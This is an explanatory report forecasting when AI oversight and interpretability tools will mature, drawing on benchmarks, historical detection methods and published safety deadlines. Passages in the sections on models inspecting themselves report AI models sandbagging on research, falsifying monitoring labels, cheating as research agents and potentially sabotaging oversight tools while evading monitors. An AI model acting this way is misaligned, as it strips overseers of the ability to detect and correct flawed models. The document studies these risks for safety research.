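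*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments for a given problem. Each model described an experiment in words, the same coding agent ran it, and the model decided what to try next, so coding skill did not affect the comparison. The eight tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts, and 24 human experts attempted them under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best expert on each task to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

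The quality of the models' final results, measured against the expert's final score, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and did not accelerate. Recent models are therefore reaching a good answer much sooner, but their best answers are improving at the same rate as before. That speed is very valuable for capability research, where computing time is expensive. Oversight tools have to become more reliable than anything experts have built so far, so their developers may gain less from a model that quickly matches what experts already achieve. The tasks were designed to be easy to verify, and the benchmark does not test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

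*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using the views of experienced researchers as the answer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

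Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by having the researchers talk through their disagreements, keeping only the judgements they felt strongly about, and choosing pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. If experts barely agree on which safety research is promising, developers have little reliable data for training a model's judgement.

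AI's poor judgement about research affects capability research as well as safety research. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared these with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but were far behind on specific approaches. Capability research can probably make more progress despite this weakness, because a few people can set a direction and let agents work towards a measurable goal. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that progress in AI research in general could still speed up massively if AI did everything except choose the overall direction.

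### What developers report about themselves

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, which is one level below full autonomy on a scale from Epoch AI. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. IT之家 reports that, to get the figure, the company assembled about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI had automated.

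The 26% covers all research and development, so it does not show whether Claude leads more of the capability work than of the safety work. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this estimate concerns capabilities. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. They recommend that companies measure the difference through AI evaluations, staff surveys or randomised trials. Surveys are the easiest, but METR doubts their accuracy because its trials found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

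The amount of research also depends on the resources it gets. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The company calls this figure conservative because it counted work as capability research if it helped safety and capabilities equally. As AI does more of the research, developers could shift labour to oversight by giving agents different tasks, which is much faster than hiring and training people.

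### When a model helps to inspect itself

Developers will want the newest models to help build oversight tools because those models are the best at research, but the tools have to find flaws in those same models. A model with a hidden goal could leave a blind spot in a tool, report that a weak tool works well, or do the work badly.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that models could deliberately underperform on machine-learning experiments and research decisions without simple AI monitors detecting it. In its July 2026 case studies, models from several developers falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. Researchers set up the situations in these studies, so the results don't show that any model has sabotaged real oversight research. Such sabotage would be hard to detect because monitors can miss it.

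A small amount of sabotage could matter a great deal because it would affect the very models the tool is meant to catch. In the earlier example, the tool caught 90% of flawed models, and a model that passed had a 1.2% chance of being flawed. If a quarter of the flawed models had helped build the tool and could reliably evade it, that chance would rise to about 3.7%. Tests on model organisms would still show a 90% catch rate, because the organisms had no part in building the tool.

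Relying on AI can also distort results even when the AI has no hidden goal. An AI monitor may miss the same errors as an AI researcher from the same model family, because their training was similar. This dependence is already common. Claude rated how much of Anthropic's work Claude had automated. In TasteVal, an auditor running on Opus 5.5 checked submissions for cheating, including those from Opus 5.5. It flagged none of the final submissions from current frontier models. People reviewed what the auditor flagged, but that review could not reveal cheating it had missed. Kwa notes that Claude, but no second person, had checked the mathematics behind the estimate of researchers' output.

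### Ways to trust research by a model that nobody trusts yet

The simplest protection is to test an AI-built tool on unseen problems that the AI cannot access. A model can produce persuasive arguments for a bad tool, but it cannot easily make that tool find flaws in model organisms when it has no information about those flaws. This protection depends on the test being hard to game, and Wen and colleagues found that using unfamiliar data from the same field did not ensure that. Some methods that exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding problems also did well on the supposedly different test sets. They recommend using entirely new datasets. To test for hidden goals, people would have to build many such datasets, and the results would still apply only to the kinds of flaw those people had thought of.

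Formal proof gives stronger assurance where it is possible. AI models already write proofs about software, and a computer can check those proofs line by line, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. But a proof needs an exact statement of what it is proving, and no one has defined mathematically what it means for a language model to have no deceptive plans.

Developers could also give the work to a more trusted older model. Anthropic tried this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Its best solution used only about 2,000 training examples. This is encouraging because the weaker model didn't need to understand everything about the stronger one. However, it did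 need benchmarks that measured the failures correctly, and a stronger model might recognise those benchmarks. Someone must also have used earlier tools to establish that the older model is trustworthy.

Another approach is to monitor AI research agents while they work. In its experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work, and the model found attempts to cheat in 39. The company is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning. It warns that this may not hold for future models, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests the warning is justified.

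People can also check the work themselves. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent inventing them, so people can review much more research than they could produce. But the team expects agents to eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only results, and suggests training agents to keep their work understandable. The volume of work to review is also a problem. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents each week, and that about 50 of those reach a person.

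Outside evaluators have less interest in a favourable answer. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can verify safety practices and monitor key figures such as the share of research that AI leads. The evaluators would probably need AI to get through that much material. They could use another developer's model, which might share fewer blind spots with Claude, although models trained on similar data may still make many of the same mistakes.

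## How long comparable detection methods took to mature

Nobody knows how much work remains before an interpretability tool or a monitor is mature, so forecasters can't work out a date from the rate of progress alone. They can partly avoid this problem by choosing a set of similar past projects, called a reference class, and recording how long each one took between the same two milestones. Then they adjust the result for known differences between those projects and the new one. Records of past projects include unforeseen delays, which people tend to leave out when they plan a project step by step.

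Four detection methods make a reasonable starting reference class for oversight tools: seismic detection of nuclear tests, urine tests for a doping drug, magnetic resonance imaging and formal verification of software. For each, a forecaster needs the dates of the first idea, the first working demonstration and the start of dependable use. The last date is the hardest to establish, because people often rely on a method before anyone has measured its error rates.

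### Seismic detection of underground nuclear tests

The idea of detecting nuclear tests through the ground dates to July 1945, when seismographs recorded the first atomic explosion. The first test fully contained underground was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada in September 1957. Stations as far away as Alaska recorded it.

Recording a seismic shock was much easier than identifying its cause. Several thousand earthquakes a year produce signals about as strong as those from a small nuclear test. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War agreed in Geneva on a network of about 170 land stations, which they expected to work for explosions as small as roughly five kilotons. American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting off the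 bomb in a large cavity. In a 1966 experiment, the measured factor was about 70.

Inspectors could have visited the sites of doubtful events, but by 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The test ban treaty signed that August therefore covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries had better ways to detect them, such as collecting radioactive debris from the air. It did not cover underground tests, and the nuclear powers later carried out more than a thousand of them. Better seismology might not have changed this, since both governments also had military reasons to keep testing.

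Seismologists gradually learned to tell underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes by comparing waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that travel along its surface. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons and to check compliance mainly with seismic stations. They then argued for over a decade about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so analysts who applied the Nevada calibration overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. An auditor who measures a tool's error rates on one family of AI models and applies them to another could make the same kind of mistake.

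Countries agreed on a global monitoring network as part of the comprehensive test ban of 1996, which has still not entered into force. In 2006, the network detected North Korea's first test, of less than a kiloton. Seismic detection therefore took about 17 years from the Rainier test to become dependable enough for a treaty on large explosions, and nearly 50 to be proven on a very small one.

### Urine tests for EPO

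Erythropoietin, or EPO, is a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells. Doctors give a synthetic version to people with anaemia, and endurance athletes have misused it since the mid-1980s, according to *Blood doping by cobalt. Should we measure cobalt in athletes?*. The International Olympic Committee banned it in 1990, when no test could distinguish the synthetic version from the natural hormone. As a stopgap, the cycling and skiing federations stopped athletes from starting a race if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood, but an athlete could dope and stay below that limit. *Examining the Current and Future Scientific Field of Antidoping* describes how this rule removed the leader of the 1999 Giro d'Italia just before the finish.

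Natural and synthetic erythropoietin (EPO) carry slightly different sugars, which give them different electric charges. Wide and colleagues published work on detecting this difference in 1995. In 2000, Lasne and de Ceaurriz's *Recombinant erythropoietin in urine* described a test that separates the two by charge. Seppa's *New tests may catch bicyclers on dope* reported at the time that the pair had access to 102 stored urine samples from the 1998 Tour de France. They ran the test on the 14 with the most EPO, and all 14 showed the synthetic pattern.

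The journalist Leff reported that a blinded trial with about 1,000 people was still under way as cycling's governing body prepared to decide on the rEPO test. Sports authorities adopted the test soon afterwards. Cyclingnews' *Pitfalls in the rEPO test* criticised them for relying on only three international publications.

According to *Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration*, the test had low sensitivity and could detect synthetic EPO only for a short and variable time after an injection. Athletes responded by taking smaller doses more often. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* describes an experiment in which ten athletes took small doses twice a week for eight weeks and none tested positive. In 2009, cycling introduced the Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks each athlete's blood values over time for suspicious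 changes. In 2014, *Recombinant Erythropoietin in Humans Has a Prolonged Effect on Circulating Erythropoietin* still reported a lack of valid and sensitive tests and cited trials in which passport methods had missed many users. Researchers were still measuring error rates in 2019, in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*.

*The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* cites estimates that 14% to 39% of athletes dope, compared with 1% to 2% sanctioned each year. Those figures cover all banned substances, so they don't give the EPO test's miss rate, but they suggest that many athletes who dope are not caught. The test took only five years to go from idea to demonstration, but if sport needed it by the time of the 1990 ban, it was at least 24 years late.

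### Magnetic resonance imaging

An optimist might choose MRI as the comparison, since Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI". In 1946, physicists found that atomic nuclei in ordinary matter absorb and emit radio waves in a magnetic field. Raymond Damadian reported in 1971 that tumours and healthy tissue from rats gave different signals, and in 1973 Paul Lauterbur published the first MRI image, which showed two tubes of water. Damadian's team scanned a human chest in 1977, and a single cross-section took almost five hours. By 1980 a group in Aberdeen had produced scans that helped doctors diagnose patients, and American regulators approved commercial scanners in 1984.

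MRI took about 13 years to go from the idea of using it on tumours to approved use, and seven from the first scans of people. Counting from 1946 gives 38 years. The starting point for interpretability is similarly ambiguous, since researchers were studying the insides of neural networks long before they tried to audit a language model.

MRI had several advantages that may explain how quickly it matured. Physicists already understood where the signal came from. Lauterbur could compare his image with the two tubes of water he had scanned, and doctors could compare a scan with what a surgeon or pathologist later found. Interpretability researchers can rarely check claims about a model's reasoning this way, and a model, unlike a tumour, might learn to evade detection.

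### Formal verification of software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, with a computer checking every step. People have tried to verify operating systems since the 1970s, according to Klein's *Correct OS kernel?*. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists a checked proof of the four-colour theorem and a verified compiler called CompCert as milestones from 2005. The first full proof for a general-purpose operating-system kernel, the core that controls the hardware, came in 2009 with seL4.

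Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, reports that the proof covered 7,500 lines of C code and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The verification is usually said to have taken 20 person-years. Heiser (2009) puts it at 22, with 12 spent on the kernel itself and 10 on general tools, and estimates that repeating the work would take six. The proof work exposed about 460 bugs in the code, design and specification, whereas testing had found 16. The team could design the kernel to be easier to verify, as Klein (2009) describes in detail, but developers cannot design a language model's internals that way.

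Progress after 2009 was slow. Proofcraft, which maintains the proofs for the seL4 kernel, announced in August 2026 that it had finished proving the kernel's security on one modern type of processor (Proofcraft, 2026). It had completed the basic correctness proof for that processor in 2024.

Two months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

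The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything in its specification. Claude's proofs are much narrower. They show that 239 test programs built from the libraries exit without crashing on any input under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of one kind of computer. The libraries may have other bugs, and Claude patched some of the code before proving anything about it. Multiplying 123 by 20 person-years would therefore not give the labour saved.

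The speed-up is still very large. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had explained in advance that this field might get one because a small, reliable checker rejects bad proofs and the model tries again. Interpretability research has no comparable checker. Even with such a checker, people still have to decide what to prove, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications and choosing the right model of the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

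| Method | First idea | First working demonstration | Dependable use | Years from demonstration to dependable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic detection | 1945 | 1957 | About 1974 for large tests | 17 |
| EPO urine test | 1995 | 2000 | Not by 2014 | More than 14 |
| MRI | 1971 | 1977 | 1984 | 7 |
| Formal verification | 1970s | 2009 | 2026, for narrow properties | 17 |

### The studies behind the 17-year figure

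Larger studies avoid relying on four hand-picked cases. Redwine and Riddle (1985), in *Software Technology Maturation*, traced software technologies from a key idea until they were ready to spread widely, and concluded that this generally took 15 to 20 years. They dated the stages of each technology, which Pfleeger (1998) lists as running from basic research and concept formulation to exploration by people outside the original group. *Software's Chronic Crisis*, a 1994 article in *Scientific American*, gives a similar figure of 18 years for a research innovation to enter ordinary practice.

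Their cases included Unix, cost models, structured programming and a US Air Force regulation, few of which resemble a detector. They also included formal verification, 24 years before the seL4 proof.

In medicine, people often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such lags and found that few were comparable. Three of them arrived at 17 years by measuring different things. Balas and Bohen added up separate stages taken from other studies. One stage ranged from 6 to 13 years, and including that range makes their total 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues traced citations back through four generations of papers on newborn care, a span of 13 to 21 years depending on the treatment. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it.

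Morris and colleagues suggest that the agreement may arise partly because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, so studies tend to miss the longest lags. Only one of the 23 papers measured the time until doctors used a treatment in practice. Individual lags also varied widely around the averages. In one study, the time from the enabling research to a marketed drug ranged from 11 to 67 years, with a mean of 28.

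In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) tried to make measurements of research time comparable by choosing 11 milestones with clear dates, such as regulatory approval and first routine use. They also allowed stages to overlap, because research on a treatment often continues after doctors start using it. Forecasters of oversight tools would benefit from a similar list. Otherwise, one forecaster can call a tool mature when it is first used in an audit, while another waits until its error rates are known.

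The 17-year figure is therefore better evidence that lags of a decade or more are common than that any particular lag will be 17 years. It also should not count as independent support for the two 17-year lags in the table, since slightly different milestones would change both.

### What the class predicts, and how it is biased

If an oversight tool is a typical member of the class, its lag is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth among the five, so it has a 1 in 5 chance of taking less time than MRI's seven years. If the sparse autoencoders of 2023 were interpretability's first working demonstration, there is a 20% chance of a mature tool before 2030. If the first demonstration was instead the successful audits of 2025, the date moves to 2032. Both dates are well after 2027, when AI research would become fully automated according to simple extrapolations.

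This estimate leaves out methods that never matured, the most relevant of which are attempts to detect lies. The police officer John Larson built a polygraph in 1921. In 2003, a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were still too inaccurate for screening employees as possible spies. Researchers began trying to detect lies with brain scans around 2000, using the same kind of machine that had taken seven years to mature as a way of finding tumours. In 2012, an American appeals court upheld a decision to exclude such evidence. Adding these two failures to the class lowers the chance of a method maturing in less than seven years from 1 in 5 to 1 in 7.

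Studies of research lag often have the same bias by design. Several of the studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed started from a successful treatment or a highly cited paper and worked backwards, so they could not include treatments that never reached patients, however long people had worked on them.

Most of the cases also had no adversary. The exceptions are nuclear testing and doping, where governments and athletes had reasons to hide what they did. In both, specialists could detect obvious cases long before they could detect concealed ones. Athletes needed time to learn what would get past the EPO test. A capable model might work out how to evade a tool much sooner, particularly if its training data includes papers about the tool. Developers also replace their models every few months. Forecasts based on these cases are therefore too optimistic about tools for detecting deliberate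 deception, though not necessarily about tools for finding accidental faults.

But AI labour is a reason to expect oversight tools to mature faster than these methods did. Of the four, only formal verification has had any, and only in the last year, when it progressed far faster than its history would have suggested. How much of that speed-up carries over to oversight depends on whether AI helps oversight research as much as it helps capabilities work.

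With only four cases, the choice of cases also matters a great deal. Including radar would have made these methods appear to mature faster. British engineers first showed that they could detect an aircraft by its radio reflections in February 1935, and about five years later, in the summer of 1940, the air force was relying on a chain of radar stations against an enemy that wanted to avoid detection. But the British government expected a war and spent accordingly, so far more work went into those five years than into five years of most research projects.

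### Calendar time or effort

The development of radar suggests that a forecaster should perhaps count the work done on a problem instead of the years that have passed. This choice can change the forecast more than any of the adjustments above.

Suppose we know only how long people have worked on a problem without solving it. A simple assumption is that the chance of its needing more than a total time t falls in proportion to 1/t, so half of the problems that last six years also last 12. For a field that is a years old, the chance of finishing within r more years is

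1 − a/(a + r) = r/(a + r).

If the field is six years old, its chance of finishing within three more years is 3/9, or 33%.

Now apply the same assumption to cumulative effort, and suppose that this total doubles every year. After three years, the field has put in 2³ = 8 times as much work as it has today. The chance that the problem needs more than that is 1/8, so the chance of finishing is

1 − 2⁻³ = 87.5%.

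Both calculations assume we know equally little about how hard the problem is, and they differ only because effort is growing. If researchers did the same amount of work every year, cumulative effort would rise from six units to nine, and the effort clock would also give 33%. Once we assume a doubling rate, the field's age affects only the calendar clock. People disagree about how young interpretability is, and counting 12 years instead of six lowers the calendar clock's estimate to 20%.

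The 87.5% also depends heavily on the 1/t rule, which implies that an unsolved problem has a 50% chance of being solved by the time total effort has doubled. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, also uses effort, but with a more cautious assumption, to estimate when developers will find algorithms that match the human brain. Erdil measures effort by cumulative computing power. The amount needed could lie anywhere between what developers have already used and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ operations, with every tenfold increase equally likely to be enough. Erdil expects the total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 or more remaining tenfold steps and so gives about a 20% chance of finding the algorithms by then.

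Interpretability has no natural upper limit like that one. If we assume that the work needed is at most 1,000 times what researchers have done so far, and spread the probability in Erdil's way, an eightfold increase gives a 30% chance (log 8 / log 1,000). The effort clock can therefore give a lower figure than the calendar clock's 33%, and anyone who quotes a figure from either should also state the assumed difficulty.

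### Which clock fits interpretability

Several facts favour counting effort rather than calendar time. Interpretability researchers do not have to wait for patients to recover or for an earthquake to happen. Even in medicine, a crisis can shorten development. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses how a vaccine could take 17 months instead of 17 years. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the pandemic's start, though the vaccines also drew on many years of earlier research.

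Mathematics offers a more extreme example. A Dutch computer scientist proposed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem around 2005, and a community project to write one began in 2024. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude then completed such a proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. On the calendar clock, a problem that had stood for 21 years would have had about a 0.14% chance of being solved in any given 11 days. This example was chosen after it was known to have succeeded, and Claude had a proof checker, but it shows that the calendar clock can be badly wrong when the amount of labour suddenly increases.

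However, yearly doubling is a demanding assumption, because it requires researchers to do as much work each year as in all previous years combined. If interpretability had 150 full-time researchers in 2025, close to Goodfire's guess, it would need the equivalent of 1,200 by 2028. Hiring alone probably won't achieve that, though AI agents might if they can do the work.

Extra effort also tends to bring diminishing returns, because people and agents working in parallel duplicate each other's ideas. If useful progress grows only with the square root of effort, three doublings of effort multiply progress by about 2.8, and the chance under the 1/t rule falls from 87.5% to 65%. If the last of the three years must go to validation that nobody can speed up, that correction alone lowers the chance from 87.5% to 75%. With both corrections, the chance is 50%.

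The effort required may also grow. EPO researchers faced a harder problem each time athletes changed their methods. If cumulative effort doubles every year but new models raise the total required by 50% a year, the chance of finishing in three years is 1 − (1.5/2)³, or about 58%. If the total required also doubles every year, the extra effort brings the field no closer to a mature tool.

Whether to forecast from research effort or calendar time probably depends on which work remains. Inventing methods and improving them on model organisms should track effort fairly closely, since agents can run those experiments in parallel and score the results. Learning how often a tool misses a real hidden goal requires confirmed cases, which would not appear much sooner even with a thousand more researchers. Developers can therefore reasonably use effort to forecast when a tool will help them choose which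 transcripts to read, but the date when they can release a model because the tool found nothing should be closer to the forecast from calendar time.

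## Published deadlines for oversight tools and how they have fared

AI developers and safety researchers have published deadlines for oversight tools. They know the work far better than someone extrapolating from seismology or MRI, but they may choose an ambitious date to attract staff or motivate colleagues. By December 2026, enough of these deadlines had passed to start comparing them with what happened.

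### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, or by July 2027. Alignment means getting AI systems to follow human intent. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the new team.

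The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then have it do much of the remaining work. The team would need oversight tools to establish that this system was trustworthy, including automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns in a model's internals. It would check the tools on model organisms.

Leike gave interim dates in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). By mid-2025, the team should know which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy, leaving mostly engineering work. By mid-2026, the team should have mostly finished that researcher, provided models were capable enough by then. If they weren't, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. This partly tied the deadline to the capability threshold, which makes sense because having the tool ready before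 the capabilities it must check matters more than meeting a calendar date. Leike also said OpenAI would have to tell the public if it missed the goal.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and folded its work into other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A second Fortune (2024) article, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the team never received the promised computing power. In 2026, Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share of computing power at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If accurate, that is a tenth or less of what OpenAI had promised.

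The deadline is seven months away, but OpenAI is very unlikely to meet it by its own standard. A footnote to the 2023 announcement requires a solution to include evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety community. OpenAI's researchers now expect one of the main tools, chain-of-thought monitoring, to become less effective.

The capability Leike was waiting for arrived roughly on schedule, though at another company. In 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers outperformed people on a clearly scored alignment problem. But they also cheated, and developers still lack the tools to show that such a system is trustworthy.

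This case is weak evidence about how hard the tools are to build, because OpenAI stopped funding the plan as described. It is better evidence that a project can lose its people and computing power before its published deadline, a risk that technical forecasts tend to leave out.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Amodei wrote in an April 2025 essay on interpretability that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reach the point by 2027 where it "can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei would also "bet strongly" on a more complete diagnostic tool, the "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), but thought AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

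If powerful AI arrived at the early end of that forecast, the complete tool would be three to nine years late. Amodei hoped to use a one- or two-year lead over China to work on interpretability, but that wouldn't close even the smallest gap. The plan could therefore work only if powerful AI came later than Amodei feared, or if the less complete tool of 2027 was good enough.

The criteria for meeting the 2027 goal are unclear. "By 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is less than four weeks away, or before it ends. "Most model problems" can only be measured against a list of problems. Amodei mentions tendencies to lie, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks when describing the eventual tool, but nobody knows how many such problems a given model has.

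Evaluators have two practical ways to count detected flaws. They could measure the share of flaws that auditors find in model organisms, which gives a clear answer but covers only flaws that people thought to plant. Or they could record every serious problem found in a model during its first year of use, then check how many the developer's interpretability work had flagged before release. The second method uses real problems but leaves out any that stay hidden for the whole year, which are the ones the tool is most needed for.

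Evaluators would also have to decide whether to count only the improvement that comes from interpretability. "Reliably" should mean that repeated audits of the same model usually succeed, so one success in ten runs wouldn't be enough.

The goal is far from met by any strict count of planted flaws, because auditors with interpretability tools still failed in most runs of the 2026 experiments. Under a looser reading, it could already count as met, since Anthropic has included interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. To learn from this goal, forecasters would need to choose a scoring method before looking at the results.

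Other specialists have made bolder predictions, both optimistic and pessimistic. Eric Ho of Goodfire predicted that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. His phrase "fully decode" is even harder to score than Anthropic's goal. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

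### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, first published in February 2026, is the most detailed public record of safety deadlines. Anthropic archives superseded versions of each goal in *Previous goals* (2026), so readers can see what changed. The table combines that archive with the October 19, 2026 version of the roadmap (Anthropic, 2026).

| Goal | First target date | Changes | Status on October 19, 2026 |
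|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report on keeping customer data | April 1, 2026 | None | Done March 29 |
| Choose one to three experimental security projects | April 1, 2026 | None | Two projects under way by April 2 |
| Initial study of an extremely secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | New date of September 30 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Prototype that verifies which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | New name, broader approach | Working prototype |
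| Proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None | Done by July 8 |
| Upholding Claude's constitution, including alignment audits | October 1, 2026 | Narrower wording in July | Dropped in its current form, partly done |
| Automated red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | None | Done October 6, 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
| Records and AI analysis of all critical internal AI development | January 1, 2027 | None | Open |
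| Broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Two more areas in October | Open |
| Proposal on outside evaluators inside AI companies | December 15, 2026 | New in October | Open |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | New in October | Open |

The security study was four and a half months late because Anthropic moved staff and money to its broader security improvements. In May, the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and planned to run models in isolated ones soon, so it may have been too pessimistic in May.

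Red-teaming means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic wanted an internal red-teaming method that could find at least as many ways past its filters for dangerous requests as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks. It compared its automated system with people on eight questions and three generations of its filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties ran for weeks or months.

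Anthropic had expressed only "moderate confidence" that this would work, because it was a research problem. The original goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison used filters only for biological weapons. Still, the company had described its test in advance, and the result was clear.

The alignment goal went less well. It had several parts, and Anthropic scored them separately in October:

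- The company kept its public constitution, a description of how it wants Claude to behave, up to date. It had narrowed this promise in July so that it applied only to versions used to train models that Anthropic then deployed.
- It ran a new check on a sample of its training data and rewards, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely.
- Interpretability became an important part of its alignment assessments.
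- It tested its alignment arguments on model organisms, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

On October 19, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective. According to the roadmap, Anthropic still expects to have consistent, systematic alignment audits in place by the time AI can automate large amounts of research, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027.

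In the original text, Anthropic set a higher standard for interpretability than becoming important. It aimed for a "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", which is close to the uplift that researchers measure in audit experiments. The company was moderately confident about the parts of the assessments that used interpretability and highly confident about the rest. It warned that it might not finish applying interpretability to a new frontier model until after the model's release. Such a delay could recur with every new model, and would be a small-scale case of oversight tools arriving after the capabilities they must check.

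### Which goals Anthropic met on time

Goals tended to be met on time when the result was easy to check. It is clear whether a report is finished or projects have been chosen. A successful attack on a filter is also easy to verify, because the attacker can show the harmful answer that got through. Anthropic's red-teaming system only had to do at least as well as people had, not find every weakness.

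The alignment goal had no such comparison. "Thoroughly" testing an argument has no obvious end point, and the new check on training data may have found nothing because it missed the same problems as the old reviews. Of the seven goals that Anthropic has finished or retired, this was the only one mainly about whether its own model could be trusted. One case does not establish a pattern, but it fits the evidence from automated research, where AI made fast progress on problems with a clear score.

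A forecaster can use the record to estimate the chance that Anthropic meets another deadline. Five of the seven goals finished no more than a week after their first target date. Laplace's rule, a simple correction for small samples, estimates the chance of success next time as

(successes + 1) / (attempts + 2) = 6/9, or 67%.

But two of the five successes were documents and one was a decision about what to work on. Two of the four goals that required substantial technical work were met on time, so the same rule gives 3/6, or 50%. The two technical goals due on January 1, 2027 will soon add to this record.

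These estimates rely on Anthropic's own scoring. The company chose the goals, wrote the tests and decided whether it had passed them, and some parts of the roadmap are not public. Judgements such as "broadly achieved" also leave it a lot of discretion. The company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't deliver, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* similarly argues that the safety policy behind the roadmap depends on trusting the company, because Anthropic can change its goals at any time and would presumably judge its own safety arguments.

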